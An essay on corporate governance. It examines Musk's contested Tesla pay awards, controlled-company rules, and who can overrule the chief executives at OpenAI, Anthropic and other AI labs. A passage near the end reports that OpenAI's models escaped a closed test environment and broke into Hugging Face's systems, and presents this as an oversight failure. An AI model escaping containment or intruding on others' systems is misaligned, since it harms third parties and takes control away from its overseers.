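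Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over the award. Kathaleen McCormick, who heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, found that Musk and his brother Kimbal, also a director, had recused themselves from most of the meetings and all of the votes. With a third director on leave for much of the period, six directors were left to decide for Tesla.

| Director | Part in the award | Ties to Musk and his companies |
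|---|---|---|
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Chaired the compensation committee and led the work | Had known the Musk brothers for over 15 years; he and his firm invested tens of millions of dollars in Musk's companies |
| Antonio Gracias | On the committee and its working group | Close friend who spent holidays with Musk's family; he and his fund made billions from Musk's companies |
| Brad Buss | On the committee, but optional in the working group | No personal tie; owed about 44% of his wealth to Musk's companies |
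| Robyn Denholm | On the committee, but optional in the working group | No personal tie; later made $280 million from selling part of her Tesla options |
| James Murdoch | Voted as a director | Friend who had taken family holidays with Musk |
| Linda Johnson Rice | Voted as a director | Friend of Gracias, who recommended her for the board |

The two committee members with the closest ties to Musk did most of the work. The committee gave a smaller role to the other two, who were less conflicted and could skip the working group's meetings.

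### How Musk shaped a decision he didn't vote on

Musk proposed the award's basic structure in a phone call with Ehrenpreis on 9 April 2017. He suggested fifteen blocks of 1%, one for every $50 billion that Tesla added to its market value. Tesla's staff started modelling his idea the next day. The committee first discussed his pay in June, without seeing any terms. In July it saw some alternatives, but the presentation included a valuation only for Musk's proposal.

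Todd Maron, Tesla's general counsel, organised the staff work and carried messages between Musk and the committee. He reported to Musk and had been his divorce lawyer. In June Maron's team drew up a timetable that gave the committee less than three weeks to finish. The pay consultant asked for more time and Ehrenpreis refused, but the schedule slowed when Musk no longer wanted to hurry. Musk changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the award.

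In November Musk decided to ask for less, but the formula he chose would have given him about 29 million shares, up from 25 million under his first proposal. After Maron sent him the calculation, Musk cut the request to about 21 million. He told the court that this was "me negotiating against myself." Ehrenpreis, whose job was to bargain for Tesla, testified, "We were not on different sides of things."

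By the time of the vote, Musk had suggested the structure, set the pace of the process and lowered the amount he was asking for, and people who worked for him had prepared the papers. A chief executive is entitled to tell the board what he would like to be paid. The problem at Tesla was that nobody independently worked out what the company needed to pay.

One slide in August included the question of whether Musk needed any more pay, given the shares he already owned. McCormick found no evidence that any director discussed it. The agenda for a September call with Musk included whether the award should require some kind of commitment from him, but nobody raised it, although he was also running SpaceX, his rocket company. Musk told the court that discussing a time commitment would have been "silly".

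McCormick concluded that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of this award, though he owned only 21.9% of it. She relied on his roles as founder, chairman and chief executive, his ties to the directors and the way he ran the process. The defendants therefore had to prove that the award was entirely fair. Approval by Tesla's other shareholders could have moved the burden of proof to Tornetta, but it did not because the proxy statement (the document asking for their votes) wrongly called key directors independent and left out important facts about the process.

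The defendants argued that Tesla had given Musk about 6% of the company in return for $600 billion of growth. McCormick admitted that this sounded attractive. But the shares Musk already owned earned him more than $10 billion for every $50 billion of growth, and he had said he meant to stay involved with Tesla for life. The board could have answered that it was paying for his attention, which he might otherwise have given to SpaceX. That answer is much weaker because the award did not require him to spend any particular amount of time on Tesla.

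### Why the Delaware Supreme Court gave it back

McCormick cancelled the award. In June 2024 Tesla's shareholders approved it a second time, but she refused to change her ruling. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, she found that a vote held after the judgment couldn't cure the risks of a deal with a controlling stockholder, and that the second proxy statement was also misleading.

On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the award, by then worth about $139 billion according to press reports. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the justices decided only that cancellation was the wrong remedy. Cancelling a deal is supposed to return both sides to where they started, and no court could return the years Musk had spent working for Tesla. Tornetta received $1 because he had not established a right to any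 other remedy.

The ruling doesn't vindicate the board, because the justices did not decide whether the award was fair or whether the second shareholder vote had ratified it. WSGR, a law firm that advised Tesla's compensation committee on the award, quotes them as having "varying views on the liability determination". The justices also left open many questions about when a shareholder is in control, as Bell, Kristy and Grasso point out in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*.

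The ruling makes a badly run pay process less risky for a chief executive. Lawsuits take years, and if he meets his targets in the meantime, a judge may be unable to cancel the award. Shareholders who object would do better to seek damages or a partial reduction as well as cancellation.

### The 2025 award

Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in June 2024. In September 2025 its board proposed another stock award for Musk, this one of about 424 million shares in twelve blocks. To earn all of them, he must raise Tesla's value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets that include delivering a million robots. The shares would then be worth close to $1 trillion.

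A special committee of two directors, Denholm and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, handled the award, and the Musk brothers stayed out of the board's vote. The earlier committee had ignored the question of whether Tesla needed the award to keep Musk. This committee had a better answer, because Musk had raised the possibility of leaving to pursue other interests. Denholm warned shareholders that Tesla could lose him if they voted no. The risk of his leaving made the award easier to justify, but raising it also helped Musk in the negotiations.

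Denholm was an awkward choice because she had sat on the 2018 committee and had described her gains from Tesla options as "life-changing". Some critics also objected that the new award still set no minimum for the time Musk must spend on Tesla.

More than 75% of the votes cast on 6 November 2025 favoured the award. Musk could vote his own shares, roughly 15% of the company, which had not counted towards the approval of the 2018 award. If about three-quarters of all shares were voted, around two-thirds of the other votes still favoured the award. The terms were public and widely debated, so this vote is much better evidence of informed consent than the 2018 vote.

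### Altman's missing equity

OpenAI's board has considered whether its chief executive owns too little of the company. In September 2024 the press reported talks about giving Sam Altman 7% of a restructured OpenAI, worth about $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said directors had discussed whether giving Altman equity would be good for the company and its mission, but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 without giving him a stake.

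Dina reports that Altman called his decision not to take shares a mistake in an interview published in October 2026, and described having no equity as "trust-destroying". People found it hard to believe that he wasn't motivated by money, and presumably wondered what he was getting instead.

Equity would reduce Altman's conflict of interest over Helion only a little, because a 7% stake in OpenAI would cost him seven cents of each dollar OpenAI overpaid Helion. It would also give him a new reason to put profit ahead of the mission. The usual argument for a large award is that the company might otherwise lose him, but this looks weak, since he told an interviewer that he had the most interesting job in the world and that there was no more "stuff" he wanted.

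The board already knows what Altman would like, just as Ehrenpreis knew what Musk wanted after one phone call with him. If the board reconsiders Altman's pay, the directors should decide whether OpenAI needs to give him anything before they discuss how much, and they should use advisers who don't report to him.

### When the founder can replace the board

A chief executive's absence protects the company only if the remaining directors can say no without losing much themselves. Suppose Holm owns 60% of her company's votes. If a committee rejects her supplier's contract on Tuesday, she can sign a written consent on Wednesday that replaces its members. She may never do this, but they know that she can. A director who earns $50,000 a year from the seat may not care much about losing it, but one who expects to make millions from it has a strong reason to find the contract acceptable.

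The amended section 144 of Delaware's corporation law treats someone as a controlling stockholder if he holds a majority of the votes, has the right to choose a majority of the board, or holds at least a third of the votes and has managerial authority that together give him power equivalent to a majority. Someone with less than a third of the votes and no right to choose a majority of the board isn't a controller, even if the directors admire or depend on him.

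Under this definition, McCormick could not have found that Musk controlled Tesla with a 21.9% stake. A court could still examine an award like his closely if the directors who approved it weren't disinterested, but a plaintiff would have to overcome the presumption that protects independent directors of listed companies. The fixed threshold lets boards know in advance which rules apply, but it excludes the kind of control she described, which came mostly from personal loyalty and a founder's reputation.

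Before SB 21, a company that wanted the most lenient review of a controller's deal needed approval by both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Now it generally needs only one of the two, unless the controller is taking the company private. The shareholders' vote was the more valuable protection, because a controller can remove directors who oppose him but not shareholders.

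Nasdaq exempts a company from having a mostly independent board and an independent compensation committee if one person or group holds more than half the votes, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The NYSE has a similar exemption. So a chief executive whom the board can't realistically remove may also be present when it sets his pay.

SpaceX uses this exemption. *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Musk owns about 45% of the company but has roughly 82% of the votes, because some shares carry ten votes each. Only holders of those shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. The board has set aside a billion more high-vote shares for him, which he will receive only if the company's value reaches targets of up to $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars.

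### Deals with Musk on both sides

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, while running Tesla, which was also developing AI. In June 2024 several Tesla shareholders sued him in Delaware, alleging that he had breached his duty of loyalty by starting a competitor and diverting staff and scarce AI chips to it.

In March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had bought his social media company, X, in exchange for shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. According to press reports, investors had no vote and one bank advised both companies. Musk controlled both, so recusing himself would have achieved little unless he had also given someone else the power to refuse the deal. The harm was limited because many investors owned shares in both companies, and someone who owns 1% of each doesn't lose if one overpays the other.

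Tesla's shareholders had much more reason to worry about Tesla investing in xAI, because many of them owned no part of xAI. In November 2025 they voted on a non-binding proposal for such an investment. It received about 1.06 billion votes for and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 54% of the votes were in favor, but Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with 43% support.

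In January 2026 Tesla disclosed that it was investing $2 billion in xAI anyway. The board had the legal power to invest, and Tesla said it was buying on the same terms as other investors in the funding round. That is decent evidence that the price was fair, since those investors were risking their own money, but it doesn't show that Tesla needed the shares. Tesla should have explained which directors approved the investment and what part Musk played, particularly after such a close vote.

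SpaceX bought xAI the next month in a share deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Tesla's investment in xAI became a small stake in SpaceX. Musk again controlled both sides. Neither company was listed at the time, so neither had to disclose who had voted or who had recused themselves. SpaceX's charter now sends shareholders' claims to arbitration, so a dispute about the price might never reach a public court.

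On 20 October 2026 Musk said that independent directors at Tesla and SpaceX had formed special committees to explore combining the two companies. He said he couldn't take part in the talks because he was a "conflicted party". *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that he also endorsed the merger and said the companies had set up the committees at shareholders' request. The directors on both committees therefore know which answer he wants, as OpenAI's staff did when they reviewed the investment in Helion.

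Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX's committee is evaluating a combination, while Tesla's is exploring ways of "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX. Under that wording, Tesla's committee can consider something short of a merger. By 8 November neither company had announced terms, and SpaceX's committee had made no decision, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026).

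Musk's personal stake in the merger terms depends on the difference between his percentage holdings in the two companies. Suppose he owns 20% of Tesla and 45% of SpaceX. If the terms move $1 billion of value from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he loses $200 million on Tesla and gains $450 million on SpaceX, for a net gain of $250 million. Tesla's committee therefore has the more important job. It is also in the stronger position, because Musk can't replace Tesla's directors with his own votes alone.

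### What changes in Texas

Tesla and SpaceX are now both incorporated in Texas, where it is harder for shareholders to sue. Since May 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the shares, before they can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. Both companies have set the minimum at 3%, which would have prevented Tornetta, who owned nine shares, from bringing his case. At a company worth $2 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $60 billion.

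A shareholder who owns enough shares to sue must also prove more than he would in Delaware. The Texas statute presumes that directors of listed companies acted in good faith and were properly informed. To win, the shareholder must rebut that presumption and show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Musk's lawyers would not have to prove that an award or merger was entirely fair.

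Texas has one useful procedure that Delaware lacks. A board can ask a court to decide whether a special committee's members are independent before they consider a deal. At Tesla in 2017, such a hearing might have exposed Gracias's family holidays with Musk before the negotiations began. The procedure would work best if shareholders with stakes worth less than $60 billion could also give evidence.

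The Business Times reported in June 2026, in *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla*, that legal experts said shareholders who objected to a merger could do little about it. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and they can vote on a merger if it needs their approval.

### Did the shareholders agree to this?

Founders can reply that nobody forced investors to buy their shares. SpaceX disclosed Musk's voting power before it sold shares to the public in June 2026, and the price rose nearly 20% on the first day. Investors may sensibly prefer a founder who can ignore short-term pressure. Tesla's shareholders have voted for Musk's awards three times, and those who held their shares after 2018 became much richer.

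Shareholder consent is a good argument for the 2025 award, but a weaker one for permanent control. Tesla's shareholders can reject the next award if this one disappoints them, but SpaceX's ordinary shareholders can't remove Musk. Index funds also had little choice about buying SpaceX shares. Before the share sale, CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and the New York City and State comptrollers objected to SpaceX's arrangements, calling them "the most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at that scale.

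Founders also argue that a large stake gives them the same interests as other shareholders. This is true when Tesla decides how to build a better car, but much less true when it sets Musk's pay or buys from a company in which he owns a larger share than he does of Tesla.

A conflicted deal can still be fair. Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel company, for about $2.6 billion in shares in 2016, when Musk was the largest shareholder of both. The board set up no special committee, and the trial judge found that Musk had been more involved than he should have been. But the judge also found the price fair and ruled for Musk under the strictest test. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2023, after years of litigation.

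Before bargaining over a merger with SpaceX begins, Tesla's committee could announce that it won't accept any deal without the approval of a majority of the shares Musk doesn't own. Those shareholders would have to be satisfied with the price, and Musk couldn't replace them if they weren't. If the merger is as good as he thinks, it should be able to win their approval.

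## Who can overrule the chief executive at today's AI labs

Sam Altman doesn't hold enough shares to replace OpenAI's directors, unlike Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares a controlling vote with six co-founders and can't use it alone. Altman or Amodei could therefore lose a board vote about himself, at least on paper. The outcome would depend on which directors remain after he recuses himself, who chose them and whether he can remove them later.

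OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second body above the ordinary board that chooses some or all of the directors and is meant to protect a public mission. Altman sits on OpenAI's, but Amodei doesn't sit on Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The old nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept 26% of the Group's shares, plus a special class of stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the special stock lets the Foundation appoint all the Group's directors and replace them at any time. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) made the Foundation's continued control a condition of not objecting to the change.

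The Group's board could dismiss Altman. If it refused, the Foundation could replace the Group's directors with people who would. But Altman and most of his fellow directors sit on both boards.

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. The eighth, machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, attends the Group's meetings without a vote. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*) and sit on both boards. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. If nobody has left or switched since, the Foundation has eleven directors and the Group has nine.

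The Foundation's board would add little if it had the same members as the Group's, but even two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board could decide a close case. Suppose four of the Group's eight outside directors want to dismiss Altman and the other four don't. The motion needs five votes, so it fails. At the Foundation, the four who want to dismiss him, plus Kolter and Christiano, make six out of eleven. If an ordinary majority is enough, they could replace the Group directors who opposed the dismissal. Before Christiano joined, they would have had only five votes out of ten, so they would have needed Altman to leave the room.

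The two attorneys general seem to have recognized this problem. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition campaigning to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, complained in September that OpenAI hadn't yet named one. Days later, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining "the OpenAI nonprofit board". If he serves only on that board, his appointment meets the purpose of the requirement but may not meet its exact wording, which calls for a "current" director, meaning someone already on the board in October 2025.

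Shareholders also have some power over the Group's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, although they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the shares, and employees and other investors held 47%. To reach two-thirds without the Foundation, they would have needed about nine-tenths of those shares. That much agreement would be hard to get, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return in 2023, and Microsoft offered them jobs. With enough votes, shareholders who wanted to protect Altman could remove up to three of the nine directors in a year, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements.

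### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs covers dismissing the chief executive or specifies when he must leave a meeting. OpenAI promised "robust" conflict of interest policies but did not give their terms. It also promised that only independent directors would sit on the Group's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. This keeps Altman out of the votes on his pay and on board candidates, unless the full board takes those decisions back.

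Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board, which includes Altman, decides who qualifies, so he may have a vote on which of his judges count as independent. He ought to recuse himself from that decision, and OpenAI could easily say whether he does. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish its standard for independence. It also points out that Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. I don't think buying ChatGPT subscriptions would stop a bank's chief executive from judging Altman fairly, but a director whose bank depended on OpenAI's products might want to avoid another crisis there.

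Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties to each. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. The compliance officer is a slightly odd choice, because that officer works for the company the Foundation is supposed to oversee.

The attorneys general can't dismiss Altman, but they can go to court. The OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if those directors failed to remove OpenAI Group directors who were undermining the mission. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the Group's mission or a reduction in the Foundation's power to appoint directors. It doesn't have to give notice before dismissing or reinstating a chief executive.

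These promises last only as long as the officials insist on them. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI can't end the memorandum on its own, because that requires both sides' written consent. But the attorneys general in both states are elected, and their successors may care less about holding OpenAI to its promises.

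### The committee Altman left

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, two weeks after several leading safety researchers began to leave. Its members included Altman, three outside directors and some of the company's technical managers. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board.

There was a reasonable case for including Altman in a short internal review, since he ran the processes and would have to carry out any changes. But he was also helping to judge his own management. The review recommended independent oversight of safety, and in September the board made the committee a permanent body with the power to delay a model's release. Altman left the committee, and Kolter became its chair.

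The board set out the committee's powers in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024. As a director, Altman must have signed it, so he agreed to the powers of the committee that would oversee him. This is harmless when the chief executive is giving up power, but it means the directors defined the committee's powers in terms he was willing to accept.

The committee's independence now depends on several of the promises to the attorneys general. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on the Group's board. Its members may consider only the mission, not shareholders' potential losses, when they decide safety and security questions. They can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The chair can attend all the Group's board and committee meetings and gets the same papers as the Group's directors. The Foundation must tell California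 in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The rule about staying off the Group's board applies only to the chair. Nothing in the memorandum stops the Foundation from putting Altman back on the committee as an ordinary member. The 2024 consent may rule it out, but OpenAI hasn't published that document.

The committee also has no power over Altman's job. If its members came to think he was hiding safety problems from them, they could block one model after another, but they would have to persuade the rest of the directors to remove him.

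### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its second body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a single share of a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, says this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three.

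The trust has five seats. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic puts it. Trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees in October: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

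The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, but the directors they elect can do so by a board vote. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them. Amodei has no vote at the trust, so he has no need to recuse himself there. He may still have some influence over who becomes a trustee, depending on what "consultation" means.

The chief executive's recusal could matter a great deal on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the board as of early October. Chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, held the two seats elected by common shareholders. Yasmin Razavi held a seat elected by investors. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of the four board seats the trust fills, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

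With six directors, a motion to dismiss Amodei needs four votes if he takes part, so the trust's three directors would have to win over Razavi or Amodei's sister. If he recuses himself, three votes out of five are enough, and the trust's directors could dismiss him on their own. If his sister also recuses herself, they would still need three votes, out of four. She should recuse herself, as Kimbal Musk did from Tesla's votes on Elon's pay, because few people could judge a brother's job impartially.

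Filling the empty seat would make this much less important, because the trust would then have four of the seven directors, enough to dismiss Amodei whether or not he voted. By leaving the seat empty for months, the trust gave up its majority. The charter then in force also let the chief executive break ties, so on ordinary questions Amodei could win a vote that split three to three. If he had a conflict of interest, he lost the tie-breaking vote but kept his ordinary one. Few other published rules at AI labs take any vote away from a conflicted chief executive.

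### Can the founders overrule the trust?

The share sale added another special share, Class F, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of every director whom the trust doesn't choose. Like Ines Holm, Amodei could therefore remain a director after the board dismissed him as chief executive. His seat is probably safe as long as most of his co-founders support him.

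Amodei can't cast the Class F vote by himself. If most founders can't agree, the share's votes are split the same way as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to their company for 90 days. The founders therefore need one another, whereas Musk needs nobody's agreement at SpaceX. But they have worked together for years, and all of them would lose some power if the trust's directors began dismissing founders.

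Class F has no economic rights, and Lichtenberg notes that founders can keep their say over it after giving away 98% of their shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Giving away shares weakens the profit motive that the trust was set up to balance, but it also means that founders with few shares left would lose little money if they kept a bad chief executive.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company included this provision in case the experiment went wrong. The trust agreement wasn't public in early October, according to loops, so outsiders couldn't check how large a majority was needed.

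Anthropic has since created Class E shares for employees other than the founders. According to Anthropic's amended filing, the *S-1/A-1*, these shares carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Overruling the trust seems to be one of them. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

If he is right, this is a serious weakness when the trust has to judge the chief executive. Employees work for the chief executive, and many own shares whose price might fall if he left. OpenAI's staff could only threaten to quit in 2023, but Anthropic's staff could help defeat the trust in a legal vote. The arrangement has some merit, because trustees who choose their own successors answer to almost nobody, and a company needs some way to stop them if they act foolishly. But the people who can overrule the trustees shouldn't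 depend on the chief executive being judged.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It counts as a controlled company, so Nasdaq doesn't require it to exclude its chief executive, Dario Amodei, while directors discuss his pay. Nasdaq still requires the independent directors to meet regularly without managers, and an independent body of the board to review deals in which insiders have a stake.

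### One vote more than everyone else

Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. Press reports in 2025 said that her vote on its board outweighs all the other directors' votes combined. The reports remain unconfirmed, but Delaware law would allow the arrangement. Section 141(d) of the state's corporation law lets a company's charter give one director more votes than the others, and any reference in the statute to a majority of the directors then means a majority of their votes.

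Suppose Murati has five votes on a board with four other directors, who have one vote each. The total is nine and a majority is five, so she can pass anything alone, and the others can't outvote her even if all four agree. The same is true of a board of any size if she has *n* + 1 votes and there are *n* other directors, because the total is then 2*n* + 1 and a majority is *n* + 1.

The extra vote matters because a tied motion fails. With four votes against four, she could block any motion but couldn't pass one. She would be safe from dismissal but would need at least one colleague's support to approve her own pay.

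Murati's recusal could also stop the board from acting at all. The default quorum is five of nine votes, and only four remain if she leaves, so the others can't hold a valid meeting. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third, or three votes, which would let the others decide without her. But she controls any board vote to change the bylaws, and she can return to the meeting whenever she dislikes where the discussion is going.

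Murati would still have a reason to let others decide on a deal with a business she owned, since their approval could bring the deal within section 144's safe harbor. If section 144 is read literally with section 141(d), it might even require a committee for every such deal, because Murati would have an interest in the deal and alone hold most of the board's votes. Directors who wanted to dismiss her would have no such rule to help them.

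In June 2026 Murati argued publicly that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). But if the reports are accurate, her own board can't check her. She saw at OpenAI how quickly a board can lose control of a company, and a founder who had lived through that might well want to make sure she never lost control herself.

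### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so Alphabet's management can replace its head without a board vote. The lab's chief therefore doesn't judge himself, but a similar conflict arises at Alphabet. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, both sit on its board and together hold slightly more than half of its shareholder votes. If they agreed, they could replace directors who opposed them.

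Meta's AI research is also part of a larger company, but that company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is still its chief executive. He chairs the board and holds about 60% of the shareholder votes. That is enough to replace the directors, who have the legal power to dismiss him.

### The labs compared

| Lab | Who can dismiss the chief | Is the chief a member? | Who chooses the members | Known recusal rule |
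|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Group's board, or the Foundation by replacing that board | Yes, of both boards | The Foundation chooses the Group's directors | Conflict policies promised, but no public rule about his job |
| Anthropic | The board; the trust can replace most of its directors | Yes, of the board; no, of the trust | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders' share decides the rest | Until the share sale, no casting vote when conflicted |
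| Thinking Machines | In practice nobody on the board, if reports are right | Yes, reportedly with a majority of votes | Not public | None known |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | No board vote needed | Alphabet's board appoints its top management | Nasdaq's rules on insiders' deals, which apply to Alphabet |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Yes, as chair | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | Nasdaq's rules on insiders' deals |

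Recusal matters most at OpenAI, because Altman has one vote on each board and no shares to vote, and the outside directors can dismiss him without his support. His seat at the Foundation is hard to justify. The Foundation exists partly to overrule the Group's management, and it could question him at any time without making him a director. OpenAI would lose very little if he gave up the seat, and the Foundation would become more like Anthropic's trust, which can discuss Amodei without asking him to leave because he is not a member.

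Anthropic has the better design on paper, because the trustees who choose most of its directors neither work for Amodei nor own shares. I would have more confidence in it if the trust kept all its seats filled and employees couldn't help overrule the trustees. At Meta, and at Thinking Machines if the reports are true, recusal might improve a decision that the founder doesn't care much about, but it can't stop the founder from blocking a decision he or she strongly opposes.

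No lab in the table has published a rule on what its chief executive must do when the board discusses whether to dismiss him. Each lab could write one in a paragraph. It might say that he gets the complaint in writing, answers it, leaves before the debate and doesn't contact directors or staff about it until the board has voted. Directors could agree on such a rule much more easily now than during a crisis.

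### Do the overseers know enough, and will they act?

Critics of these structures doubt that part-time outsiders will ever use their powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control of OpenAI "is illusory", because he saw no sign that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, but the board could not make the dismissal last, which supports his general point.

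Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than approve releases. But a short delay harms OpenAI far less than losing Altman would, and Kolter didn't explain what was wrong with the models.

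The doubt about whether the committee knows enough is harder to answer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about earlier failures of the same kind. A committee that learns about problems from management can't act on those that management has missed or played down.

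Anthropic's trustees may have a similar problem. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members need judgment about people more than technical skill, because their main job is to choose directors. But the directors they had chosen by October came from streaming, corporate finance and pharmaceuticals. If Amodei told these directors a model was safe, they would have to rely on other experts to judge whether he was right.

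OpenAI's Foundation recently appointed a director, Christiano, who is plainly able to disagree with management. When he joined, he wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But he will be one of eleven directors and has no evident staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away its money.

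Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must supply the staff and access that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could use this right to get engineers who report to Kolter and can read the company's safety records directly. Altman has a vote on that board, and he should stay out of that decision too.

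## What research says about recusal and board independence

Recusing a chief executive is useful only if the other directors then decide differently. Boards meet in private, so researchers mostly study what they can see from outside, such as who sits on a board and whether it dismisses the chief executive after a bad year. Laboratory experiments examine disclosure, the first step of recusal, more directly.

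### When disclosure makes advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes experiments in which volunteers estimated the value of coins in jars, with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high, and some of those had to disclose this. Disclosure could make the advice more biased, and the volunteers didn't discount it enough to compensate.

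The researchers gave two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel morally free to push their own interest, and they exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports the same team's later experiments on both mechanisms.

Suppose a fair rent for Ines Holm's data centre is $10 million a year. If the directors don't know about her stake in the supplier, she might tell them $11 million is fair, and they would believe her. If she has disclosed the stake, she might say $13 million. The directors would then subtract $1 million for bias and settle on $12 million, which is further from the fair rent than if she hadn't disclosed her stake.

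Not every experiment finds this. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that real-world conditions such as feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm in some experiments. Directors have more of these protections than a volunteer in the jar experiment, since they can compare Holm's earlier forecasts with what happened and can dismiss her. But Cain and Banker doubt the encouraging results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A chief executive who has put hundreds of millions of dollars into a supplier probably believes in it, so directors who look for a lie won't find one and may become less wary.

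Conflicts should still be disclosed, but this is a reason to go further and get advice from somebody else.

### Do outside directors dismiss more readily?

Weisbach (1988), in *Outside directors and CEO turnover*, compared companies where outsiders made up more than 60% of the board with companies where they made up less than 40%. He counted directors as outsiders if they neither worked for the company nor had extensive dealings with it or its senior managers. Chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs over poor results where outsiders dominated the board.

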